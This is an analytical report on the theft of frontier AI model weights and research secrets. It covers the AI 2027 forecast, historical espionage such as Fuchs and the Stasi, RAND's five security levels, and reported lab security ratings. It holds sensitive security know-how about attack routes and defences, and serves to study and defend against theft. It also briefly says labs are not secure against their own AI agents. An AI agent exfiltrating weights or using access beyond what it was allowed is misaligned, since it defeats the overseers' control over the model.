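| Security level, secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Employees with access to key secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Those leaking them to China | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Secrets are harder to protect than weights because they are much smaller and employees can reproduce them from memory. On Dean's figures, a thief has to get out two terabytes of weights a month but only one kilobyte of secrets. That is a ratio of two billion to one, although Dean puts it at about a million.

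The last two rows show why the forecast relies so heavily on compartmentalization, which limits each person and system to the information their task requires. Dean starts by assuming that 0.5 percent of the employees with access are leaking, roughly the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff. If each person's risk is independent, the chance of at least one leaker is 63 percent in a group of 200 and 39 percent in a group of 100. In the story, the last spy keeps sending secrets to Beijing for months after OpenBrain has secured its weights, until American investigators wiretap the staff in August.

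Dean drew partly on polls at two security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, and 17 agreed that no company would reach level 5 security for its weights without legal pressure and government help. In January 2025, a group of about ten gave a 51 percent chance that 200 top researchers in an American government project would include a foreign spy or a coerced person, even after screening, and a 32 percent chance for a Chinese project. These are the opinions of a few dozen people, and nobody has data on how often such thefts succeed.

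The smaller group gave only a 47 percent chance that the US government would learn of a theft of weights within a month. Dean raised this estimate because he expected the government to be paying closer attention by then, and he assumed it would find out in time. In the story, OpenBrain finds out the same morning. The scenario is therefore more optimistic about detection than its own poll, and it doesn't cover what would happen if a theft went undetected.

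### How the scenario compares with events up to December 2026

The scenario sets the theft in February 2027, so events can't yet confirm or refute it. China also steals Agent-2 in Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), but this variant appeared on the AI Futures Project's own blog and borrows the original scenario's companies and models, so it adds little support.

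In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. If the whole scenario unfolds at the August pace, the theft moves to between April and November 2027. This range is only a rough guide, since the date also depends on a decision in Beijing.

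Lifland and colleagues found that the predicted gap of six months was about right, as it was about seven months by one measure of overall capability. They also still think 12 percent is a reasonable estimate of China's share of AI computing power. They were most clearly wrong about the Chinese government, as they have seen no sign that Beijing has merged its AI companies' research or made computing power a top priority. In the story, the merger lets DeepCent use almost half of China's AI chips, so a Chinese company that stole a model today would have far fewer chips to run it on.

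They are also unsure that American labs have reached level 3, which OpenBrain has by mid-2026. They point out that Anthropic and OpenAI aren't yet secure against their own AI agents, though security may be better for the weights alone.

In the scenario, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it, but Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the real lead among the top American companies is zero to two months. A thief who wants a model near the frontier can therefore target the least protected of several labs.

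A stolen model would also have been worth less in 2026 than Agent-2 is in the story. In August, Kokotajlo's central estimate was that AI doubled the speed of coding at the leading companies. Research as a whole speeds up less than coding does, because experiments still need chips. This could change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The forecasters at FutureSearch, who had found the scenario far-fetched before its release, wrote a year later that many of its predictions looked close to reality.

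### Aschenbrenner's case for guarding secrets first

Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness in June 2024, a few months after OpenAI dismissed him. He expects AI to advance as much through better algorithms as through more computing power. Labs used to publish these improvements, so many companies could build decent models, but the leading labs have stopped. Aschenbrenner expects those labs to pull years ahead of China if they can keep their improvements secret.

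Aschenbrenner also predicted that labs would run out of data for the existing method of training ever larger models on internet text. They were already working on techniques to replace it, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and synthetic data, and a country without these techniques would be stuck. Since the labs were likely to find them within a year or two and had the security of start-ups, he concluded that the decisive secrets would leak within 12 to 24 months, well before anyone built a model whose weights would be decisive. He thought it inconsistent that Washington accepted huge costs to make computing power perhaps three times more expensive for Chinese labs while algorithmic secrets of about equal value were leaking.

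Aschenbrenner argues that strict security is worth slowing American labs, though some people object that it would slow them too much. He thinks the country is better off moving at 90 percent of its pace and keeping the lead it gains than having a rival steal everything at once. He also expects the government to crack down on security eventually, and thinks this will slow research far more if the labs have to build their security from nothing.

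Aschenbrenner disagrees with those who think the United States would stay just ahead even if its secrets leaked. He argues that China might build larger computing clusters, and that a lead of one or two months, unlike one of one or two years, leaves no room for safety work.

Aschenbrenner thinks labs can keep secrets, because trading firms protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the details of a given breakthrough. Dean's starting rate of leakers supports keeping these groups small, since at that rate a group of 30 would have only a 14 percent chance of including a leaker.

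The 24 months in Aschenbrenner's prediction ended in June 2026. Nobody can check the prediction directly, because a leaked idea may leave no trace, but one of the techniques he named reached China quickly. OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, in December 2024, and DeepSeek released the comparable R1 a month later. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the real gap was wider, since OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months. If DeepSeek worked out the method itself, better security at OpenAI would have gained little time. Aschenbrenner's case is strongest for discoveries that rivals would take years to make on their own, but he doesn't show that the important discoveries are of that kind.

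Some people believe China already gets all American AI research and code. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China received it in "nightly downloads". If so, Chinese labs must be months behind for some reason other than a lack of knowledge, and the obvious candidate is a lack of chips.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) focuses on chips. In its first scenario, Washington tightens export controls, stops Chinese labs from distilling American models and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second scenario, Washington leaves loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains ground by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply.

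Each scenario changes several policies at once, so a reader can't tell how much of the lead comes from chips and how much from stopping distillation. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It doesn't explain how it derived a lead of 12 to 24 months from that estimate.

Neither scenario includes a theft of weights or of internal research. Anthropic argues that better algorithms can't make up for a shortage of chips, because a lab needs chips to run the experiments that produce those algorithms. That is a good argument about a lab that does its own research, but a lab that steals the algorithms doesn't have to repeat the experiments.

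A lab with a longer lead also has more to lose from theft. Under the illustrative odds used earlier, extending the lead from nine months to 18 raises the longest delay worth accepting for better security from 2.3 months to about 5.3. If Anthropic's preferred policies lengthened the lead, its own security would matter considerably more.

### Sabotage, and the danger in the race itself

The main strategic argument against racing for dominance is that a country that builds superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, threatens other states whether or not it keeps control of the system. Those states therefore have reason to infiltrate the project and threaten to sabotage it. On this view, a secret national project like the one Aschenbrenner thinks AGI security requires would provoke attacks and fail to stay secret. If both sides expect sabotage, the threat may deter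 both from racing.

The workshop estimated even odds that a group of 200 screened researchers would include a spy, which makes the infiltration plausible. Reporting on a project's progress is also easier for a spy than getting the weights out.

Sabotage looks less reliable. Dean estimated that by December 2027 American cyberattacks would be slowing DeepCent's research by 40 percent, while Chinese attacks slowed OpenBrain's by only 5 percent. Dean wasn't responding to the case for deterrence, but a threat this lopsided would do little to deter the stronger side. The weaker side might then turn to physical attacks on data centres, which could lead to war. But Dean's figures rest on guesses about how AI will change attack and defence. If AI helps attackers more than he assumes, both projects could slow down, as deterrence requires. Even then, a state can threaten only a project it knows about,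 so it couldn't threaten one running a stolen model in an unknown data centre.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that framing AI as a race creates the danger, because each country drops safeguards for fear that the other will get ahead. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain's leaders cite DeepCent's position when their safety team asks them to stop. China wants arms control in the story, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

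The usual argument against holding back is that the rival is real, and a country that holds back alone may lose. Anthropic accepts that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to skip safety measures, and proposes building a larger lead over China. That would reduce the pressure from Chinese labs, but not from American competitors zero to two months away, so labs could go on neglecting safety and security even if China were two years behind.

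Kokotajlo and his co-writers have since recommended an agreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), presented as a plan and not a forecast, describes how decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan would also make algorithmic ideas public, leaving fewer secrets to steal.

### The assumptions that decide the outcome

How long a stolen lead lasts depends on the thief's computing power. Suppose the thief copies the victim's best model and then works at half the victim's pace, as DeepCent does. After six months it will be three months behind. Suppose instead that the victim has 11 times the thief's computing power, and that a lab needs four times as much to double its pace, as Gan assumed. The thief then works at about 30 percent of the victim's pace and is a little over four months behind after six months. Aschenbrenner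 thinks China may outbuild the United States, in which case a Chinese thief could pull ahead.

These calculations assume steady research and a single theft. When AI speeds up research, the timing of the theft matters more. In Dean's forecast, AI makes OpenBrain's research 5 times its normal speed in April 2027 and DeepCent's 4 times, so the stolen model has brought them nearly level. By December the multipliers are 1,000 and 200. A thief with fewer chips gains a lot for a few months, then falls behind faster than before unless it can steal again.

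Whether a thief can steal again depends on how fast it works and how soon the victim notices. In the AI 2027 scenario, China copies Agent-2 before OpenBrain can improve its defences, but gets only that model because OpenBrain discovers the theft quickly. If the theft had gone unnoticed for two months, the connections China used would probably still have been open in March, when OpenBrain built Agent-3, which codes better than any human. China might then have taken that model too, while OpenBrain's executives still believed they were six months ahead.

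## What past technology theft saved and when the victims noticed

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain notices the theft of its model the same morning. The United States took about four years to identify the physicist who had given the design of its atomic bomb to the Soviet Union, which by then had its own bomb.

### The design of the first Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at the Los Alamos laboratory from 1944 as part of the British delegation. He later signed a confession to passing the Soviet Union top secret information about the weapons designed there (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). The information covered the plutonium bomb, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who arrived at Los Alamos at 18, separately described the same method to the Soviets, whose scientists could then check one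 account against the other.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, with a yield of about 22 kilotons. Lobner thinks the device may have been very similar to Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, acknowledged in the 1990s that the device had followed the American design.

Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet atomic bomb project are between one and two years. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission gave that range in November 1950, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (Papers Past). In Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov says "one or two years at most". History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. The chairman and Flerov gave the same range even though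 they had opposite incentives. The chairman had a reason to exaggerate the spies' contribution because he could blame a spy for the Soviet bomb, while Flerov had a reason to play it down, since Soviet scientists were furious when former intelligence officers claimed the credit.

After Stalin ordered an all-out effort in 1945, the Soviet Union took about four years to build the bomb with the stolen design. Without the design, it would probably have taken five or six. The country still had to make its own reactors, plutonium and conventional explosives. The scientists said the intelligence helped them avoid wrong approaches but left them many questions to solve. In AI terms, Fuchs delivered something like a training recipe and some of the experiment results to a country that still had to build its data centres.

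### Why the test surprised the CIA

The CIA first estimated in October 1946 that the Soviet Union might produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows that the estimate then became more precise but less accurate. By July 1948, analysts considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

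The analysts' estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb was wrong by almost four years, and espionage accounts for at most about two of them. Most of the remaining error came from misjudging the Soviet uranium supply. The analysts believed the Soviet Union had too little good ore and that Western export controls were keeping equipment out. They concluded that the ore shortage cancelled any advantage from spies or captured German scientists.

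Soviet miners were already working usable deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence didn't know about. The CIA did have a strong clue in the calcium shipments from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany. The plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the whole United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure, in such quantities, had no use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts trusted the pre-war geological surveys instead.

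Some people make the same kind of argument when they expect a chip shortage to limit what Chinese labs can do with stolen algorithms. They may well be right, but only if they have counted the chips correctly, including smuggled ones and those made in China. An undercount would also make theft more dangerous than it looked.

After Hiroshima, Soviet scientists also knew for certain, without help from spies, that an atomic bomb would work. Steury calls this advantage incalculable. An AI lab gives its rivals some of the same certainty when it announces what a new model can do, even if it keeps the model and its methods secret.

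### How the victims found Fuchs

American code-breakers in the Venona project did not link Fuchs to Soviet messages from 1944 until August 1949, the month of the Soviet test, according to the Nuclear Museum. MI5, the British security service, began to investigate him in September. Its account, *Klaus Fuchs*, says that an interrogator confronted him in December and that he confessed a month later to spying since 1942. He was therefore detected about seven years after his first leaks and about four years after he leaked the bomb design. The decrypted messages also pointed to Hall, but the American authorities never charged him, and the public learned of his spying only in the 1990s.

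The United States discovered the Soviet bomb much sooner than it discovered the spy. It detected traces of the explosion, and the White House announced the test on 23 September, less than four weeks afterwards. According to the History News Network, this shocked the Soviet Union, which had no idea that the Americans could detect a test. A nuclear test spreads radioactive material that other countries can collect, but a stolen AI model running in a closed data centre leaves no such trace. The victim might not learn of the theft until the thief used the model openly.

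The discovery also intensified the arms race. Four days after Fuchs signed his confession, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, it is unclear whether the case affected that decision, but it definitely influenced a second order. This fits the race models, in which a leader that learns its lead has shrunk takes more risks.

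### What the Stasi's files show about the value of theft

The estimates for the bomb are informed guesses about a single project. Estimates for East Germany are closer to measurements, because the Stasi, its security ministry, kept a database of what its informants sent home. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used that database to estimate how much the theft helped East German industry.

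The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that nearly 3,000 informants supplied between 1968 and 1989. Stasi staff described each piece with keywords such as "microelectronics" or "IBM". The two economists assigned the most common keywords to 16 industries and compared the flow of information with total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. In simplified form, they estimated

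change in log(W/E) = β·(S/Y) + other factors

where W and E are West and East German productivity in an industry, S is the number of pieces about that industry that arrived over three years, and Y is the industry's output in East Germany. The change is over the next three years. The other factors include patents and the size of the gap at the start. In the working-paper version, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) put β at −0.049, which means that industries with more stolen information caught up faster or fell behind more slowly.

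This could be misleading if the Stasi had concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore made two more estimates, one based on informants who were already in place in 1970 and the other on what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both gave larger effects than the main estimate. They also looked for the same effect in 18 developed countries that didn't receive the stolen information, and found none.

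By the published estimate, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without the espionage. The working paper implied a loss of only about 6 percent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Its figures, converted here into ratios, also show what happened in the most heavily targeted industry:

| West German productivity as a multiple of East German | 1972 | 1989 | 1989 without espionage |
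|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 industries | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Computers, electronics and office machines | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

Electronics accounted for about two thirds of the information that the economists could assign to an industry, yet East Germany still fell further behind in that field. Theft slowed the decline but couldn't reverse it, because West German companies kept improving.

Most of the stolen material was of little use. Stasi evaluators gave the rating "very valuable" to only 2.8 percent of the pieces they graded, and a few high-quality pieces produced most of the benefit. This supports Dean's decision to measure a lab's lost secrets by the most useful kilobytes.

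The thief's ability mattered too. Each stolen piece of information had about six times as much effect in the quarter of cases where East Germany was closest to the West German level as in the third quarter. It had no clear effect in the quarter where East Germany was furthest behind. Chinese AI labs are only months behind the American ones, so by this measure they are well placed to use what they steal.

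Espionage seems to have weakened East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the programme a failure, partly for this reason, while Glitz and Meyersson call it a success because productivity rose overall. The programme cost little relative to its benefits, which former Stasi officers' figures put at roughly 20 times the foreign service's operating budget. Glitz and Meyersson's own estimate is higher. But when the spying ended, East German firms had to compete with Western firms that had spent decades doing research.

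West Germany exposed very few of the Stasi's informants. The theft had no measurable effect on the productivity of West German industry, so the victims couldn't have noticed it in their own results. Much of the innovation at the East German optics company Carl Zeiss Jena came from espionage, and the Stasi had opened a branch office there, but in 2000 two scholars praised the company for its competence in innovation. Researchers can study the full scale of the theft only because the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck.

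### Copies that stayed behind

Computers were among the Stasi's main targets. By 1970 East German engineers had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen Western machines, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the Dresden company Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union also decided, with its allies, to build a family of computers compatible with the IBM 360, partly so that they could run software written for the original.

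IBM introduced the 360 in 1964 and announced its successor in 1970, before the Soviet version was in regular production. The copiers gained a proven design and a large stock of software, but they had committed to a model that IBM was already replacing. They later copied the successor as well.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying weapons has become harder as they have become more complex. Imperial Germany matched the British battleship Dreadnought within three to five years, although it had only a little over a decade of experience building warships. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters, and it obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. The resulting J-20 entered service in 2017, and in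 2019 Gilli and Gilli still judged it inferior to the American F-22.

They give two reasons. First, a thief needs suitable factories, test facilities and engineers to use stolen designs. The Soviet Union, for example, learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but its milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. Second, a thief lacks tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire through experience and can't fully write down. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter, and no single engineer could have explained how to build it.

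Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. In The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), Gilli and Gilli describe a material code-named Fogbank, which the United States made for nuclear warheads in the 1980s. By the time it needed more, the experts had left and few records existed. Reproducing the material took more than a decade.

Their evidence shows that theft didn't close the gap in fighters. It doesn't show how much time theft saved, because nobody knows how long China would have taken without the stolen designs. The F-22 also took about 20 years from the start of the project to service, so China took about as long as the United States despite having much less experience. That might mean theft helped a great deal.

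The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) also objects that countries wouldn't need treaties against the spread of weapons if technical difficulty were enough to stop it. Another objection comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, which attributes the better quality of Chinese weapons to improved manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it obtained by espionage. That is compatible with Gilli and Gilli's own weaker version of their argument, that theft is most useful to a country that is "almost there" and has only a few problems left to solve.

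### Operation Aurora and the 2015 understanding

In 2009 a hacking campaign from China, known as Operation Aurora, stole intellectual property from large American technology companies. Google said in January 2010 that it had detected the attack in mid-December and that at least 20 other large companies had been targets. Detection took months, much less time than in the Fuchs case, but long enough for the hackers to copy a lot of code. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time the stolen material saved any Chinese company.

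In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. China was reorganising its military and cracking down on corruption at the time, and Washington had charged five Chinese officers with hacking, so it's hard to know how much the agreement contributed.

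By late 2018, a senior US National Security Agency official was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. Lohn remembers the optimism of 2015 and hears less of it now. He thinks the Chinese government treats hacking as one of several ways to acquire American technology, along with buying data and recruiting experts.

The understanding also relied on a distinction between theft for commercial advantage, which it covered, and ordinary espionage, which it did not. That distinction is hard to apply to AI because a frontier model is both a product and a tool for intelligence services. A government that stole one to find weaknesses in foreign software could call the theft ordinary espionage, even if it later gave the weights to a company.

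### A working copy instead of a blueprint

Most of these thieves obtained instructions or a sample and then had to build the technology themselves. A model's weights are already the finished product, so Gilli and Gilli's objection barely applies to stealing weights, as long as the thief can obtain or write the code to run them.

It applies much better to chips. Toner thinks stolen AI chip designs are of limited use without access to the most advanced factories, most of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. A thief with such a design is in much the same position as the Soviet Union was with its propellers.

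Training a successor to a stolen model falls somewhere in between. The weights don't show which data the developers rejected, how they rescued a failing training run, or which experiments suggested the next improvement. Experienced researchers know much of this, and Toner notes that they often take such knowledge with them when they move between companies or countries. But a lab's code, messages and experiment logs also contain much of it, so an intruder who copied them along with the weights would have less to work out than the J-20's engineers did.

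Theft shortened the Soviet bomb programme by between a fifth and a third, which gives a rough idea of what stealing insights alone might save. If stolen insights shortened a Chinese lab's pursuit by the same share, a nine-month lead would shrink to between six and seven months. The earlier calculation of when a security delay is worthwhile assumed that a theft would leave a lead of only two months. With the other inputs unchanged, the longest delay worth accepting would fall from 2.3 months to between 0.6 and 1.0 months. A Chinese lab that already had enough chips could save a larger share, since the Soviet Union spent most of its four years building an industry to produce plutonium.

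The advantage from a stolen AI model may also last only months, so the detection lag matters far more than it did for the bomb. A bomb from 1949 could still destroy a city in 1960, whatever the Americans had built since, and History Today calls a saving of two years or less insignificant against decades of nuclear confrontation. With AI, even a one-year lag, a quarter of the time it took to trace the bomb design to Fuchs, would be longer than a nine-month lead.

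## How well the labs are defended, according to security assessments

Most people who assess labs' defences against theft use the five security levels from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The study describes what a lab would need to protect its weights from five classes of attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts for it. Eighteen worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and the others came from government and the security industry or specialised in insider threats. Dean used the same five levels for the *AI 2027* forecast.

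### Five attackers and five levels

RAND describes each class of attacker by the people, time and money it can put into a single operation. A lab reaches a security level when it can probably stop the matching class. Each level also requires everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Main protections for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs, basic staff training |
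| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Access for few people, through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme |
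| 4 | Standard operations of state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights while in use |
| 5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state powers | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone with access, extremely reliable suppliers |

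The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for a race with China. A state agency has ten times the staff and budget of a crime syndicate, and it has powers that criminals lack, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. In 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, so it would have no trouble finding the staff.

To decide which protections belong at which level, RAND listed 38 ways of gaining access to weights, ranging from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on how likely one operation using it would be to succeed against an average technology company with level 1 security. According to RAND's announcement of the study (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs AI models,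 and the strongest state attacker more than 80 percent. Eight of the 38 methods are realistic only for states, so a lab that has prepared for criminals may have no defence against them.

These scores are for one attempt. An attack with a 10 percent chance of success each time has a 65 percent chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 standard operations a year, though they have many targets besides AI labs.

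Levels 3, 4 and 5 call for two, four and eight independent layers of security. If an attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting past any one layer, two layers would let through 4 percent of attacks and four would let through 0.16 percent. This calculation holds only if no single person, password or flaw opens more than one layer. Four layers protect no better than one against an administrator who has the keys to all of them.

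The hardware limit in level 4 relies on the size of the weights. If a server can send out only one megabyte per second, copying the 2.8 terabytes of a model like Kimi K3 takes 32 days, which gives the lab a month to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought the limit extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate use. Some also insisted that the number of people with access to the weights be in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

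The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. Their opinions about the top of the scale ranged from the view that level 3 protections would stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible, because some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, has since proposed a national effort to reach that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the level into detailed requirements for data centres.

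### Protecting what people know

Limiting the rate of outgoing data does not protect a training recipe that fits into a few kilobytes or that a researcher can explain in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore extended the scale to algorithmic insights, with five insight levels against the same five attackers. They collected judgements from 20 experts, ten at a meeting in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately, and held follow-up interviews.

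Their list has 44 methods of attack in nine categories: unauthorised code, misuse of passwords and other credentials, attacks on access controls, ways around those controls, attacks specific to AI, human intelligence, surveillance and network access, physical access, and suppliers. Thirty-eight of the methods come from the framework for protecting model weights. The other six are new, added mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking about it or letting someone see a screen.

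The experts thought that even amateurs could use several of these methods, because they depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. A lab may configure a system wrongly, leave a password exposed or forget about what a departing employee knows. Human intelligence gathering, which better software alone can't prevent, worried the experts most. It includes bribery and blackmail, but also conversations at conferences in which a researcher accidentally says too much.

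The main defence is compartmentalization, which becomes stricter at each level:

- At insight level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- At level 3, the lab sets up formal compartments with lists of authorised people. It also labels documents by sensitivity, bans personal devices for research and watches for unusual behaviour by staff.
- At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. The lab restricts foreign travel and bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers.
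- At level 5, nobody works in more than one of the top compartments. All work on protected insights takes place in isolated buildings, possibly with living quarters on site.

At Dean's assumed leaker rate of 0.5 percent, a lab where 200 employees know everything has a 63 percent chance of losing everything. If the lab instead divided its secrets equally among four separate groups of 50, the chance that somebody leaks something would still be 63 percent, but the chance of losing all four parts would fall to about 0.2 percent, because each group would have only a 22 percent chance of containing a leaker.

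Compartments are awkward for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, defence contractors and other sensitive businesses already work under restrictions like those of level 3. Levels 4 and 5 require staff vetting to government standards, shielded buildings and checks on the hardware supply chain. These measures would change how a company operates, and it may not be able to implement them without government help. Some of the buildings could take years to plan, construct and accredit, so a lab that doesn't start until it needs level 5 will finish too late.

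A lab can also protect different assets at different security levels. If it thinks attackers mainly want its model weights, it might protect those at level 4 and its research insights at level 2. A lab's rating for weights therefore doesn't show how secure its research insights are.

### How reliable the experts' scores are

The scores in both studies are opinions, and nobody has checked them against a record of attacks on AI labs at each level. In the 2026 study, the experts answered yes or no for each method, and RAND converted the combined answers into a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many experts thought a method feasible, not that it would work 80 percent of the time. In the 2024 study, most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods.

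For the 2026 group, RAND lists four experts in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence, but only one in AI research. The group is therefore probably better at judging what a spy could do than how much research a lab would lose by dividing its staff into compartments.

Experts also agreed less about state attackers than about weaker ones, and states matter most here. Those from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofed and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential. The intelligence experts may know about attacks the others have never seen, or they may be used to working in such rooms. RAND suspects its 2024 scores understate the threat. Most long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations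 they knew of had never become public.

A single security level doesn't show where a lab is weak. Strong network security doesn't make up for careless hiring, and an attacker could steal the weights from one forgotten copy on a poorly protected server, however well the lab guards everything else. RAND says its levels are a guide for security teams, not a complete standard.

### The ratings of Anthropic and OpenAI

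On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed Anthropic and OpenAI at level 3 or slightly below. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not independently verify the report.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, has studied security practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta reports that Rosen told the Financial Times the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what they needed against a state like China. Rosen thinks they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. They would also need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the government.

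Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), said the labs could do much more and that the government should require it. Her experience with state operations makes her judgement valuable, but it isn't an independent check on RAND's scale, because RAND thanks her among the experts who contributed to it.

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, published 20 months earlier, assumed that the leading lab would be at level 3 for weights and level 2 for secrets in December 2026. The reported ratings come close to the assumed level for weights, but they don't cover secrets. They also suggest slow progress since May 2024, when RAND recommended several urgent measures, including insider-threat programmes and tighter access to weights. RAND found that few labs had adopted these measures but all were feasible within a year. Thirty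 months later, by Rosen's account, the two companies had not completed level 3.

The labs' models have also become more valuable to spies. Gupta reports US officials as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed software that could break some encryption standards. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, though American officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. RAND's threat classes depend on how much a state is willing to spend on an operation. A government that would have assigned 100 people to steal a chatbot might assign 1,000 to steal a tool for reading its rivals' secrets, which would raise the threat from level 4 to level 5.

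ProtoThema reports that OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that defending against states needed more investment and cooperation with the government. It had already delayed training its next model to work on security, according to Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. Neither company disputed the rating in the responses these outlets reported.

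### What Anthropic concedes

According to Gupta, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 Risk Report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. It also said it did not believe any leading AI developer had reached the necessary level of security. The first statement is strong evidence because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. The second is weaker because Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems and looks better if they have the same problem.

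Anthropic protects its weights under its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is separate from RAND's level 3. The company first applied it when it released Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most disloyal employees. The company's policy did not cover attacks by states that target Anthropic specifically or by insiders working for a state.

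The blogger thezvi (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that ASL-3 is no longer good enough, because it would be extremely bad if someone stole Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. Anthropic set the scope of ASL-3 in 2025 for much weaker systems.

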